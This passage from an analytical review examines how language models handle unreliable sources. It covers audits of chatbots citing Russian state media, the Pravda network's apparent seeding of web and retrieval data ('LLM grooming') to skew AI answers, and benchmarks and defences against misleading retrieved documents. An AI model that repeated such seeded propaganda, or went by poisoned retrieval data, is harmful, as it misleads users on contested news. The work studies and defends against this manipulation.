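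Models discount hearsay to some extent. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) had models estimate how likely a statement was to be true before and after they received new information. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. The prompt introduced the new information with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

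Jhang tested 15 set-ups, including ones with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. New information moved the models' estimates in the right direction by an average of 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points, depending on the set-up. In 13 of the 15, the estimates moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less when the information came from "someone". In seven set-ups, including those with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, attributing the information to "someone" also made the estimates more likely to move in the wrong direction. Jhang doesn't say how much less the estimates should move in response to hearsay, and the experiment can't show whether naming an outlet would have made the difference smaller.

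A general discount can't explain Learn2Discern's results. If a model halves every update because the claim is hearsay, its updates are still larger for reliable outlets than for unreliable ones, and the rank correlation stays the same. The models also changed their answers in about half of the trials, so they were not simply ignoring the claims.

The objection is stronger if the discount is greater for reliable outlets. Reuters seldom reports a figure three times too high, so a reader who knows roughly what the figure should be may reasonably suspect that Reuters never said it. It is easier to believe that a careless website made the same claim, though not that the claim is true. This suspicion could cancel out the extra trust that a reliable outlet deserves. But describing the quotation as verified should have removed much of the suspicion, and Ashkinaze and colleagues found no rise in source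 discernment when they used that wording.

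## Chatbots and state media: audits from 2025 and 2026

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose what the models read. A public chatbot with web search finds its own sources, and some of them belong to governments with a stake in the answer. Since 2024, several organisations have audited chatbots by asking them about wars and other disputed news. Some auditors count how often the answers repeat false claims, and others how often they cite state media. Their headline figures range from 5% to 57%.

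### The Pravda network

Much of the concern is about the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that copy stories from Russian state media and Telegram channels. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) puts the network's 2024 output at 3.6 million articles, or about 10,000 a day. Pulse-Z cites a count by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London think tank, of about 6,000 a day in 2024 and as many as 23,000 a day later.

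Meduza also describes a February 2025 report by the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit. The report concluded that the network's main goal was probably to influence AI systems rather than human readers. Researchers call this "LLM grooming".

The articles could reach a model through training or retrieval. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, examines the training route. DFRLab searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training data. The archive held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

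DFRLab expects this material to "almost certainly" skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, but its evidence doesn't establish this. Each monthly Common Crawl release contains roughly two billion pages, so 40,000 articles would be one page in 50,000 even if they were all in the same release. They would make up a larger share of the pages on an obscure topic, but developers also filter the archive before training on it.

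DFRLab couldn't test whether any model had learned from the network, because most of the network's articles are newer than the training data of the model it used, Llama 3.1 405B Base. Instead, it tested older propaganda by giving the model the first sentence of an article to continue. The model reproduced almost all of the wording of an article from the Russian state outlet RT about alleged US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce anything from the website of Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. A page's presence in the archive therefore doesn't show that a model learned from it.

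The network's English-language site also provides a sitemap, a file that lists its pages for crawlers. The sitemap makes the site easy to copy, but it is weak evidence that the network writes for language models, because ordinary publishers provide sitemaps so that search engines can find their pages.

### Deliberate seeding or gaps in coverage

The best-known evidence about retrieval is a March 2025 audit. *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims 33% of the time. Sadeghi and Blachez did the audit for NewsGuard, which sells ratings of news sites and would benefit if AI companies decided they needed such ratings.

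Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts, and that it counted answers that repeated a false claim together with answers that flagged it as disinformation. They suggest that the citations could instead result from data voids, topics that reliable sources have barely covered, so that a search returns whatever exists. The newspaper item about Harbour Café would fill a data void until the health office published its report.

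In April 2025, the researchers tested ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. They ran each prompt four times per chatbot in both Manchester and Bern, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited the Pravda network. All 34 were answers to the ten prompts about narrow claims, which included names, places or figures that mainstream outlets had not covered. The other three prompts were about widely debunked claims.

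The average was 8%, but the rate varied widely between chatbots. Nearly all the citations came from Copilot, which gave only 104 of the answers, so it must have cited the network in roughly three out of ten of its answers.

These results fit the data-void explanation, but they don't rule out deliberate seeding. When propagandists invent a story, no reliable outlet has covered it yet, so they create the gap and fill it at the same time. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that data voids can be artificial. ISD's audit, *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), describes LLM grooming as a tactic that targets data voids, so the two explanations partly overlap. The Manchester and Bern results suggest that people who ask broad questions rarely encounter the network, although three prompts are a small basis for that conclusion.

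### Audits that count false claims

NewsGuard audited ten chatbots again in August 2025, this time on false claims about current news in general. According to The Decoder, the chatbots repeated the claims in 35% of cases. The rates ranged from 10% for Claude and 17% for Gemini to 47% for Perplexity and 57% for Inflection's chatbot. All the published rates are multiples of one-thirtieth, so each chatbot probably answered 30 prompts, which would mean Claude and Gemini differed by only two answers. Six of the ten chatbots repeated an invented story from the Pravda network that the leader of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep.

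The Decoder reports that the overall rate at which chatbots repeated false claims doubled in a year. Over the same period, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. If every response repeats a claim, debunks it or declines to answer, the chatbots debunked about half of the claims in 2024 and 65% in 2025. They both repeated and debunked more false claims because they answered more prompts. Whether this is worse for users depends on how much harm a false answer does compared with a refusal.

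In 2026, the US public broadcaster NPR ran a newer test with NewsGuard, described in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. The test used 30 questions about false narratives from China, Iran and Russia that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. Chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. For example, after Russian shelling damaged a historic Ukrainian monastery, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. When the testers asked several chatbots why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all of them rejected the premise.

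NPR also compared chatbots with search engines. A chatbot failed if it didn't challenge the falsehood at all, and a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. Chatbots failed less often than search engines did, even though a single accurate link was enough for a search engine to pass. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the ordinary links. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives they covered, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of theirs. But Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the 30 questions, so its result is based on very few answers.

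Google objected that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that people rarely ask such questions. NewsGuard helped write the questions for NPR's test and supplied the fact-checks used to determine the right answers. One of the NewsGuard researchers, Isis Blachez, co-wrote the March 2025 audit, so the test isn't fully independent of the earlier ones. Its debunking rate also can't be compared directly with the 65% from August 2025, because the questions and chatbots had changed.

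### Audits that count cited sources

Maristany de las Casas asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek 15 questions about the war in Ukraine, each in five languages. Of the 300 answers, 18% cited a source that ISD attributes to the Russian state, such as state media or a site with links to Russian intelligence. Only two links led to the Pravda network.

Chatbots cited Russian state sources more often when the questions were slanted. They did so in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to those that ISD calls malicious, in which the user demanded evidence for a fixed view. In one malicious prompt, the user asks for examples of Ukraine "forcibly grabbing men off the street" to conscript them. Even a truthful list would be one-sided, because the user asked only for examples that support the claim.

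Sometimes the link didn't show who had written the article. ChatGPT cited an Azerbaijani website's repost of an RT article alongside verified sources. A filter that blocked only RT's own address would have missed the repost.

*AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) reports the highest figure, with "state-aligned propaganda" in 57% of responses. It was published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favours a tough policy toward US adversaries. In October and November 2025, FDD put about 180 questions on Taiwan and the wars in Gaza and Ukraine to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and asked for sources each time.

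That percentage may not be a share of individual answers. According to the memo, the chatbots also cited Al Jazeera, the Qatari broadcaster, "52 percent of the time", with 228 citations in total. Three chatbots answering 180 questions would give about 540 answers, and 52% of those is about 281, which is more than the number of citations. The 52% is probably the share of questions for which at least one chatbot cited Al Jazeera. If FDD calculated the 57% in the same way, the share of individual answers was lower.

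FDD attributes the citations mainly to access. Major Western newspapers often charge for their articles or block AI companies' crawlers, while Al Jazeera offers more than a million articles for free. A chatbot can cite only what it can read, so state media could be prominent even if nobody deliberately seeded it. Learn2Discern found that popularity had a slight influence, so models may also favour well-known outlets.

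Demos, a British cross-party think tank, studied a single Russian operation called the Foundation to Battle Injustice. It poses as a human rights group, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary force, founded it, and the US and the EU have sanctioned it. For Demos's *GEO for Geopolitics*, Miller, Perry and Devine turned 50 of the group's narratives into prompts in three languages and collected 3,000 answers from five models.

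Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that models endorsed a narrative, repeated it uncritically or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate in 16.6% of answers. In another 30.9%, they discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and in 52% they rejected or debunked the claims in some way. GPT-4.1 Mini cited the group to support the claim that Ukraine had sent processed human meat to army warehouses.

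*AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026), the lead researcher's own summary, reports that the operation's material appeared under 437 different links. If models treat copies as independent confirmation, as they did in the experiments with repeated tables, spreading one story over many pages could make it more convincing.

Miller also argues that the group designed its pages for AI systems, because 98% of the pages the researchers checked allowed AI crawlers to extract unlimited text. *Haversack of RAG*, a polemical blog post by flyingpenguin, replies that a common WordPress plugin adds this setting by default and that Demos's own website has it too. If so, the setting is weak evidence of intent. The post also says that the report's funder, Will Perrin, helped design the UK's online safety law, and that the report argues for extending such regulation to language models.

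### Repeating a falsehood and citing a slanted source

The results look contradictory until one compares what each team counted:

| Audit | Questions | Systems | What the auditors counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | False claims from the Pravda network | 10 chatbots | Repeating the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts on Kremlin-linked claims | 4 chatbots | Supporting the claim | 5% |
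| | | | Citing the Pravda network | 8% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | False claims in the news | 10 chatbots | Repeating the claim | 35% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 15 questions on Ukraine, in 5 languages | 4 chatbots | Citing a Russian state source | 18% |
| FDD, October–November 2025 | About 180 questions on three conflicts | 3 chatbots | Citing a "state-aligned" source | 57% |
| Miller and colleagues, 2026 | 50 narratives from one operation, in 3 languages | 5 models | Endorsing a narrative or treating it as legitimate | 16.6% |
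| NPR with NewsGuard, 2026 | 30 questions on false narratives | Several chatbots | Debunking the narrative | About 75% |

An answer can cite state media and still be correct. In the Manchester and Bern test, only four of the 34 answers that cited the Pravda network used it to support a false claim. About two-thirds of the other 30 warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to known disinformation. The rest presented the network as one side of "conflicting reports", which doesn't directly repeat a falsehood but gives the sites more credibility than they deserve.

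A chatbot can also repeat a false claim from an ordinary website or from its training data, which an audit that counted only state sources would miss.

Only the count of citations is relevant to accurate but slanted reporting, because a test for false claims can't detect what a true story leaves out. But a citation alone doesn't show that the article was slanted or that the chatbot repeated the slant. To show that, auditors would have to compare both the article and the answer with the full facts, and none of these audits did so systematically.

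FDD comes closest with an example about Gaza. ChatGPT wrote that "more than 50%" of the territory was under some form of Israeli control, and cited two pages whose headlines gave 70% and 81%. FDD calls this a serious factual divergence. However, the 70% refers to "no-go zones", and the 81% also includes areas under displacement orders. All three figures could be true, because they measure different things. A reader who confused one measure with another would make the same mistake as the models in MisleadQA.

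FDD notes that the chatbots' answers were often more balanced than the articles they cited, and worries that users who click a link to check an answer will find something more extreme. Espreso's *AI chatbots quietly driving hundreds of thousands of users to Kremlin propaganda* (2026) reports an estimate that chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked sites in the last quarter of 2025. So some people do follow such links, but the estimate doesn't show what they concluded from the articles.

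### Disputes over the definition of propaganda

FDD's 57% figure depends heavily on which outlets it counts as state-aligned. FDD leaves out the publicly funded BBC because it considers the BBC editorially independent. It includes Al Jazeera because of its Qatari government funding, its ties to the ruling family and the lack of press freedom in Qatar. Someone who judged outlets by the accuracy of their articles might classify Al Jazeera differently, and the figure would probably fall sharply without it. ISD's audit covered only Russian sources, so it didn't count Al Jazeera, which helps explain its much lower figure.

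FDD's list also includes embassies and the Chinese foreign ministry. One of FDD's neutral questions is "What is China's position on the Ukraine war?" The ministry is an obvious source for the answer, but citing it would count as citing propaganda. The list also includes outlets from Singapore and from Turkey, a NATO member, although FDD describes the problem as propaganda that serves US adversaries. At the launch event, the host described the subject as authoritarian regimes "gaining influence over how Americans understand the world" (FDD, *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools*, 2026).

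ISD's concern is partly legal, because the EU has sanctioned many of the Russian outlets on its list. ISD recommends that chatbot companies block these sources or label them clearly. The European Media and Information Fund supported the work. These viewpoints influence which governments' media the auditors look for, but they don't make the counts wrong.

Results also depend on whether researchers use a chatbot through its chat window or through its API, the interface for software developers. When FDD repeated part of its test through the API, it got far fewer state-aligned sources than in the chat window. Al Jazeera appeared in answers to 45% of the Gaza questions instead of 70%, and citations of the Pravda network fell by about 80%. OpenAI made a related objection to the Demos study, which tested an API-only model that OpenAI has since retired.

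A count of state media citations means little without a comparison. FDD notes that some of the chatbots' sources did not appear in Google's first 100 results for the same question, but it chose these examples because they were striking. NPR compared links across its whole set of questions and found that AI answers mostly cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines did.

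### Are the cited sources credible, and do they support the answer?

*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by rating every kind of source. The study, presented at the computational linguistics conference EACL in March 2026, tested the ordinary web versions of GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat on 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked. The claims covered health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. Each assistant received six prompts per claim, three written as if by someone who wants to check it and three as if by someone who believes it.

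They rated the cited sites mainly with MBFC's list and left unrated sites out of the credibility percentages. To check whether the sources supported the answers, they used a Llama model to split each answer into single statements and compare each one with the most relevant excerpts from the cited pages.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Perplexity | Qwen Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations of credible sources | 75.2% | 71.4% | 86.3% | 80.0% |
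| Citations of low-credibility sources | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Average sources per conversation | 14 | 20 | 6 | 8 |
| Conversations that cited a disinformation site | 14% | 15% | 3.5% | 4% |
| Statements supported by a cited source | 82.8% | 84.5% | 86.0% | 74.1% |
| Statements supported by a credible source | 77.3% | 75.5% | 81.1% | 71.6% |

GPT-5 looks safe if one counts citations and much less safe if one counts conversations. If each citation has a probability *p* of leading to a disinformation site, independently of the others, the probability that an answer with *n* citations includes at least one is

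1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

FDD and ISD counted responses with at least one state source, so a chatbot that listed more sources was more likely to be counted, even if state sources made up no larger a share of them. If each citation independently has a 1% chance of being to a state source, the chance that a response includes at least one is about 6% with six citations and 18% with 20.

Vykopal and colleagues found around 130 disinformation sources in the four assistants' answers about the war in Ukraine, about three-quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets such as the Pravda network. GPT-4o gave slightly more low-credibility citations when the prompt came from a believer (2.7%) than when it came from a fact-checker (1.8%), but the margins of error overlap. Wording had a stronger effect in ISD's audit, possibly because its prompts demanded evidence for one side.

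Results were weakest for local claims, where credible sources supported only 53% to 67% of the statements in the answers, compared with 74% to 87% on the other topics. This may be partly because MBFC has no rating for many small sites. The researchers also acknowledge that its ratings may contain regional or cultural biases.

Between 14% and 26% of the assistants' statements had no support in the pages they cited. Even when the cited page supports an answer, the answer can still be slanted. A chatbot that repeated the *Chicago Tribune* headline about the doctor's death and linked to the story would probably score well on both measures, since the newspaper is an established outlet and the page supports the answer.

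Letting a model reason before it answers may improve its choice of sources. GPT-5 automatically switched to its "thinking" mode in 58 of 600 conversations. In those conversations, 85.8% of its citations were to credible sources, compared with 69.8% in the rest. The difference appeared in all five topics, so the mix of topics can't explain it. But the prompts that triggered the mode may have differed in other ways, so a fair test would run the same prompts with the mode on and off.

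## Estimating a source's reliability by cross-checking

A chatbot could use MBFC's ratings to judge the sites it cites, but many small and local outlets have no rating. It could also estimate a source's reliability by checking how often its statements agree with those of other sources. This can identify sources that print false statements, as long as the sources don't copy one another. But it can't identify a source that prints only true statements and leaves out important ones.

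### When retrieval makes answers worse

*Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAGuard, a benchmark for testing whether retrieval helps when the retrieved text may mislead. It contains 2,648 PolitiFact-rated claims by US presidential candidates and 16,331 documents from Reddit. The researchers left out intermediate ratings, so each claim counts as either true or false.

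The documents were labelled by giving GPT-4 a claim and one document and asking for a verdict on the claim. A document counts as supporting if GPT-4's verdict was right and misleading if it was wrong. About 11% of the documents are misleading, 16% are supporting, and GPT-4 considered the rest unrelated. In one example, a model correctly accepted a claim about 2010, then changed its verdict after reading a post about the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Models made the same kind of mistake in MisleadQA.

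Zeng and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o4-mini. Guessing would score about 50%.

| What the model saw | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 65.0% | 56.9%, 74.5% |
| The most similar Reddit document | 61.6% | 52.7%, 70.1% |
| The five most similar documents | 60.4% | 49.7%, 68.6% |
| Documents collected for that claim | 53.3% | 50.1%, 61.1% |
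| Only misleading documents | 36.5% | 26.9%, 46.0% |

All eight models did worse with retrieval than without it, although the prompts warned them that the documents might be unrelated or wrong. The last row is the least surprising, because the researchers chose documents that had accompanied wrong verdicts from GPT-4. GPT-4 might have been wrong about some of those claims even without a document. The rows for ordinary retrieval, which show a loss of three to five points, are better evidence.

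Misleading text probably isn't the only cause of the drop to 53.3%. Only 30% of the claims have a misleading document, too few to explain the whole drop unless those claims did even worse than the last row suggests. In Yigit-Sert (2026), *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, GPT-4o abandoned 38% of its correct answers after reading Wikipedia passages chosen to support them, and 57% after reading false passages. Passages that don't quite answer the question can apparently cause much of the loss in accuracy. RAGuard's documents are also all Reddit posts, so its results don't show that retrieval from better sources would reduce accuracy.

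Corrective RAG, an existing defence, lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 50.6% to 37.2%. It scores how relevant the retrieved documents are and searches the web when the scores are low. It searched the web in 70% of cases, but mostly found general pages, such as Wikipedia articles, that did little to settle political claims.

### When sources of unequal credibility disagree

*Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset called ConFact to test whether knowing a source's reputation would help, which RAGuard doesn't test. One claim in the dataset is that the footballer Paul Pogba quit the French national team over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. A Google search returned an article from Iran's Mehr News Agency that supported the claim, and a BBC article in which Pogba called such reports fake.

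The researchers turned 3,180 fact-checked claims into yes-or-no questions and collected the top ten Google results for each. GPT-4 found pages on both sides for 611 of the claims, and human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287. The correct answer is "no" for 236 of those 287, so a program that always answered "no" would be 82% accurate. When each passage voted on the answer, accuracy was 83% but macro F1 was only 49%, so the vote was hardly better than always answering "no".

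Ge and colleagues then added MBFC's information about the sources at different stages. These are the macro F1 scores on the 287 claims:

| Use of source information | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 67.8% | 67.9% |
| None, with step-by-step reasoning | 65.5% | 64.3% | 68.0% |
| Remove sources with low credibility | 63.0% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| Add credibility to the relevance score | 60.5% | 61.7% | 64.1% |
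| Describe each source in the prompt | 66.5% | 68.1% | 69.8% |
| Describe each source, with step-by-step reasoning | 66.1% | 67.8% | 72.4% |

Describing the sources to the model helped a little, but using credibility to rank passages lowered every score. The researchers suggest that the most credible source may not have the most relevant passage, and that reducing a source's description to one number loses information. Source-aware reranking worked much better in the earlier test on health documents, which came with reliability labels. In ConFact, a separate model predicted the credibility scores and made mistakes.

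People also found the sources hard to judge. Of the misleading sources that MBFC considers unreliable, the annotators rated about 70% as trustworthy. When MBFC had no rating for a source, the researchers had a language model write a description based on web searches, but these descriptions did not clearly improve results overall.

### Scoring sources by agreement

Reliability-Aware RAG (RA-RAG) does without ratings. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, keep each source's documents separate and estimate the source's reliability before any user asks a question:

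1. A language model answers a set of fact-checking questions from one source at a time. It replies "I don't know" if the source has nothing relevant, and a filter does the same to answers that the documents don't support.
2. For each question, the sources vote on the answer. At first, every source has a weight of 1.
3. The system calculates each source's estimated reliability, *ŵ*, as the share of its answers that match the winning ones:

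   *ŵ* = (answers that match the vote) / (questions the source answered)

4. It converts this into a new weight, *v* = *Nŵ* − 1, where *N* is the number of sources. It then repeats the vote with the new weights until they stop changing.

When a user asks a question, the system starts with the most reliable source and works down the list until four sources have given an answer. It adds up the weights behind each answer and chooses the one with the highest total. In a test with 1,000 sources, stopping at four cut the text processed per question by 99%, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

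The researchers tested the method on invented sources. For each question, a source had a 60% chance of having relevant documents, which supported either the correct answer or one of nine wrong ones. In the hardest test, each of the nine sources was right either 90% or 10% of the time. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries:

| Method | 1 bad source of 9 | 4 bad sources | 7 bad sources |
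|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 61.2% | 45.8% | 29.4% |
| Equal votes | 74.0% | 63.4% | 32.7% |
| RA-RAG | 73.7% | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Weighted votes with known reliability | 74.5% | 69.9% | 55.8% |

RA-RAG did almost as well as a system given every source's true reliability, even when seven of the nine sources were mostly wrong, because the bad sources rarely agree with one another. In that case, an average of 1.5 sources give the correct answer to a question, but only about 0.4 give any particular wrong one. Over the 200 questions used to estimate reliability, that difference is enough to identify the good sources.

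Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of two politicians and an X account that posts breaking news, using Google News to check their claims. The estimates were 17.5%, 53.9% and 66.0%, compared with actual rates of 16.5%, 60.6% and 73.8% in the collected claims. These results are encouraging, but the politicians' claims came from PolitiFact, so the searches may have returned fact-checks of the same claims. The researchers acknowledge that the method is harder to apply to specialised topics, where there are few other sources to compare.

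### When sources copy one another

Weighted voting assumes that sources make their mistakes independently. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, and each source is right with probability *p*. If the sources are independent, the textbook weight for each vote is the log-odds:

weight = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A source that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. The better source therefore outweighs two of the weaker ones, which have a combined weight of 0.81. But six weaker sources have a combined weight of 2.43, so they outweigh the better one, and their answer has a 56% chance of being right.

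Now suppose five of the six copied the first. Their votes add no evidence, so the comparison should be 2.20 against 0.41, and the better source has an 86% chance of being right. A system that counts all six votes would still choose the copied answer.

RA-RAG's weights differ from the log-odds. With seven sources, *Nŵ* − 1 is 5.3 for the better source and 3.2 for each weaker one, so two weaker sources would outvote the better one. That is reasonable for a question with many possible wrong answers, because independent sources rarely make the same mistake, but it gives weaker sources too much weight on a yes-or-no question. Hwang and colleagues describe *N* as the largest possible number of different answers and say it can be limited. Setting it to 2 would give weights of 0.8 and 0.2, which are closer in proportion to the log-odds.

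Copying also distorts the reliability estimates themselves. If all seven sources answer every yes-or-no question, the six identical ones win every vote and get an estimated reliability of 100%. The better source agrees with them only when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58

The source's estimated reliability is therefore 58%, and repeating the procedure only confirms the mistake. The same problem arose when copies of a model voted on rumours and made the same error.

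The experiments on RA-RAG didn't test sources that copy one another, because the researchers created each source independently. In practice, falsehoods often spread by copying, as in the Pravda network. A system would have to find out which reports share an origin before counting votes.

### How a selective source gets a perfect score

Even with fully independent sources, cross-checking tests only the statements a source makes, so it misses omissions. Suppose RA-RAG queries its sources about when Harbour Café changed hands, how many customers fell ill and when the owner shut his last restaurant, and the local newspaper's answers all match those of other sources. A further query about what caused the illness would return "I don't know" for the newspaper, because it doesn't give the cause. The formula for *ŵ* leaves out such questions, so the newspaper's estimated reliability would still be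 100%.

Keeping sources separate helps with some omissions. If a user asks directly what caused the illness, RA-RAG skips the newspaper and moves on to the health office. But if the user asks whether the café's new owner can be trusted, the newspaper's three facts look like a relevant answer from a source with a perfect record.

To solve this, the system would have to count only the omissions that matter to a particular story, because counting every omission as an error would penalise a medical journal for not covering football. But the system can't identify which omissions matter from agreement between sources.

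A newer method checks smaller pieces of text but has the same limit. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, split documents into triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object. A language model rates each triple's credibility, first checking whether the subject and object exist and then whether the relation between them holds. For example, Albert Einstein and the Nobel Prize in Physics are both real, but the statement that he was its first recipient in 1921 is false. The system combines this rating, *η*, with the triple's relevance to the question, Φ:

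*R* = *α*Φ + (1 − *α*)*η*

The researchers set *α* to 0.4, which gives credibility slightly more weight than relevance. The system then links the highest-scoring triples into chains of reasoning, because the test questions require facts from several documents.

With Llama 3 8B, adding one false document per question cut ordinary RAG's score on HotpotQA, measured by exact matches with the correct answer, from 49.9% to 19.3%. Jiang and colleagues report that, with the false document present, ReliableRAG scored 53.4% in what they call the ideal setting, but only 40.3% when an evaluator model supplied the credibility scores. In the second setting, filtering out documents with low credibility scores gave 38.6%. ReliableRAG's lead over that filter was larger on the other two datasets, at about four and six points. A second version of ReliableRAG, which turns the chains into text for the model differently,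 did worse than the filter on HotpotQA.

The evaluator has to judge the triples mostly from what it learned in training, so it will probably do worst on recent or local news. Hwang and colleagues raised this objection to an earlier method, pointing out that retrieval is meant to supply knowledge the model lacks. Even a perfect evaluator wouldn't help much with half-truths. Splitting the café item into triples might remove the word "admits" and the suggestive order of events, but every triple would be true and none would mention the virus.

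### Reading laterally

*ReadProbe* (2023) summarises work in which the education researchers Wineburg and McGrew watched students, historians and professional fact-checkers judge unfamiliar websites. The students and historians mostly stayed on the page and read it from top to bottom. The fact-checkers quickly opened new tabs to search for other information, a practice called lateral reading, and reached more accurate judgements in less time.

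Lateral reading, like cross-checking, uses other sources, but it covers more than the statements on the page. A reader of the Harbour Café item could look up who owns the newspaper, or call the health office, without first finding a false sentence.

The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which runs shared tests of search systems, has turned lateral reading into tasks for computers. Its 2024 Lateral Reading track asked systems to write questions that a reader should ask about a news article and to find documents that help answer them. The 2025 track, DRAGUN, added a written report. Zhang, Smucker and Clarke (2026), in *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems*, describe its two tasks, which used 30 articles from 28 outlets:

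- Write ten questions, ranked by importance, that a thoughtful reader should investigate.
- Write a 250-word report on what a reader should know to judge the article's trustworthiness, with references to a fixed collection of web documents.

Neither task involves a true-or-false verdict. Three assessors researched each article on the open web, and one of them merged their notes into a checklist of up to ten questions with short answers. Each question is worth 4, 2 or 1 points, depending on its importance. For an article in *The Verge* about Epic Games suing Apple, one of the most important questions is "What is The Verge?" The expected answers include its owner, its MBFC rating and its record of failed fact-checks.

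A report's score is the weighted share of the checklist that it covers:

*S* = Σ *w*·*c* / Σ *w*

Here *w* is a question's weight and *c* is the average credit for its expected answers, with 1 for a full answer, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for none. Suppose the café checklist asks what caused the illness (4 points), who owns the newspaper (4) and why the owner's last restaurant closed (2). A report that confirms every sentence in the item but answers none of these questions scores 0. A report that mentions the virus and the expired lease scores 6/10, or 0.6. Unlike RA-RAG's formula, which ignores missing answers, this one lowers the report's score for them.

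On the question task, results varied widely between articles, and different systems did best on different ones. Choosing the best matches from all the submitted questions would have given a high score on most articles, so the systems together found most of the important questions, but each found only some. Zhang, Smucker and Clarke also built an automatic judge so that other researchers can score new systems. The published rank correlations imply that, ignoring ties, it put about 94% of pairs of systems in the same order as the human assessors did for reports, and about 84% for questions.

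The checklists depend on what three people considered important, and other assessors might choose differently. The score also measures how much of the checklist a report covers, not whether the report helps people judge the article better. A report that contradicts an expected answer gets the same score as one that leaves it out, because the organisers report contradictions separately and don't use them to rank systems. A report that wrongly blamed the café's kitchen could therefore rank as high as one that didn't mention the cause of the illness.

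## Verification at the scale of the web

In the DRAGUN track, three assessors researched each of 30 news articles. The October 2026 release of the Common Crawl archive contains 2.16 billion pages. Nobody can check that many pages as carefully, but a rough estimate shows which parts of the checking are infeasible and which would only take a lot of resources.

### Pages, ratings and fact-checks

In *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, Paris, Nagel and colleagues (2026) count 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains. About 0.7 billion of the page addresses were new to the archive.

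NewsGuard says its ratings cover more than 35,000 online sources. Even if every source were a separate website, they would make up only about one in 950 domains in the release. Their share of pages could be higher, because news sites tend to be large. The average domain has about 65 pages, and if rated sites averaged 100 times as many, they would account for about 11% of all pages.

NewsGuard also gives a much more favourable figure. According to its *Report March 2026* (2026), it rates all the news and information sources that account for 95% of online engagement in the US, the UK, Canada, Germany, France and Italy. Both figures can be right, because engagement measures what people read. Training doesn't take readership into account, so a page that nobody visits can also affect a model.

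Rating more sites would close the gap slowly. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sorted domains by PageRank, a score based on how many other domains link to a domain and how important those are. The lowest-ranked 99% of domains held 70.5% of the pages with enough text to analyse. The top 1% is about 1.2 million domains, based on the size of Common Crawl's link graph that summer. Rating all of them would mean covering 34 times as many sites as NewsGuard does, and most pages would still have no rating.

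Fact-checkers publish only a small fraction of what appears on the web. According to the Duke Reporters' Lab's annual count, *2025 census* (Ryan, 2025), in the first five months of 2025 they published about 38,000 articles with ClaimReview, a tag that helps search engines find fact-checks. At that rate, they would publish about 91,000 a year, not counting untagged articles. If each article dealt with one page, checking the August release would take about 23,500 years. A single fact-check can settle a claim that appears on thousands of pages, which would shorten that time, but most pages make many claims and could need more than one fact-check.

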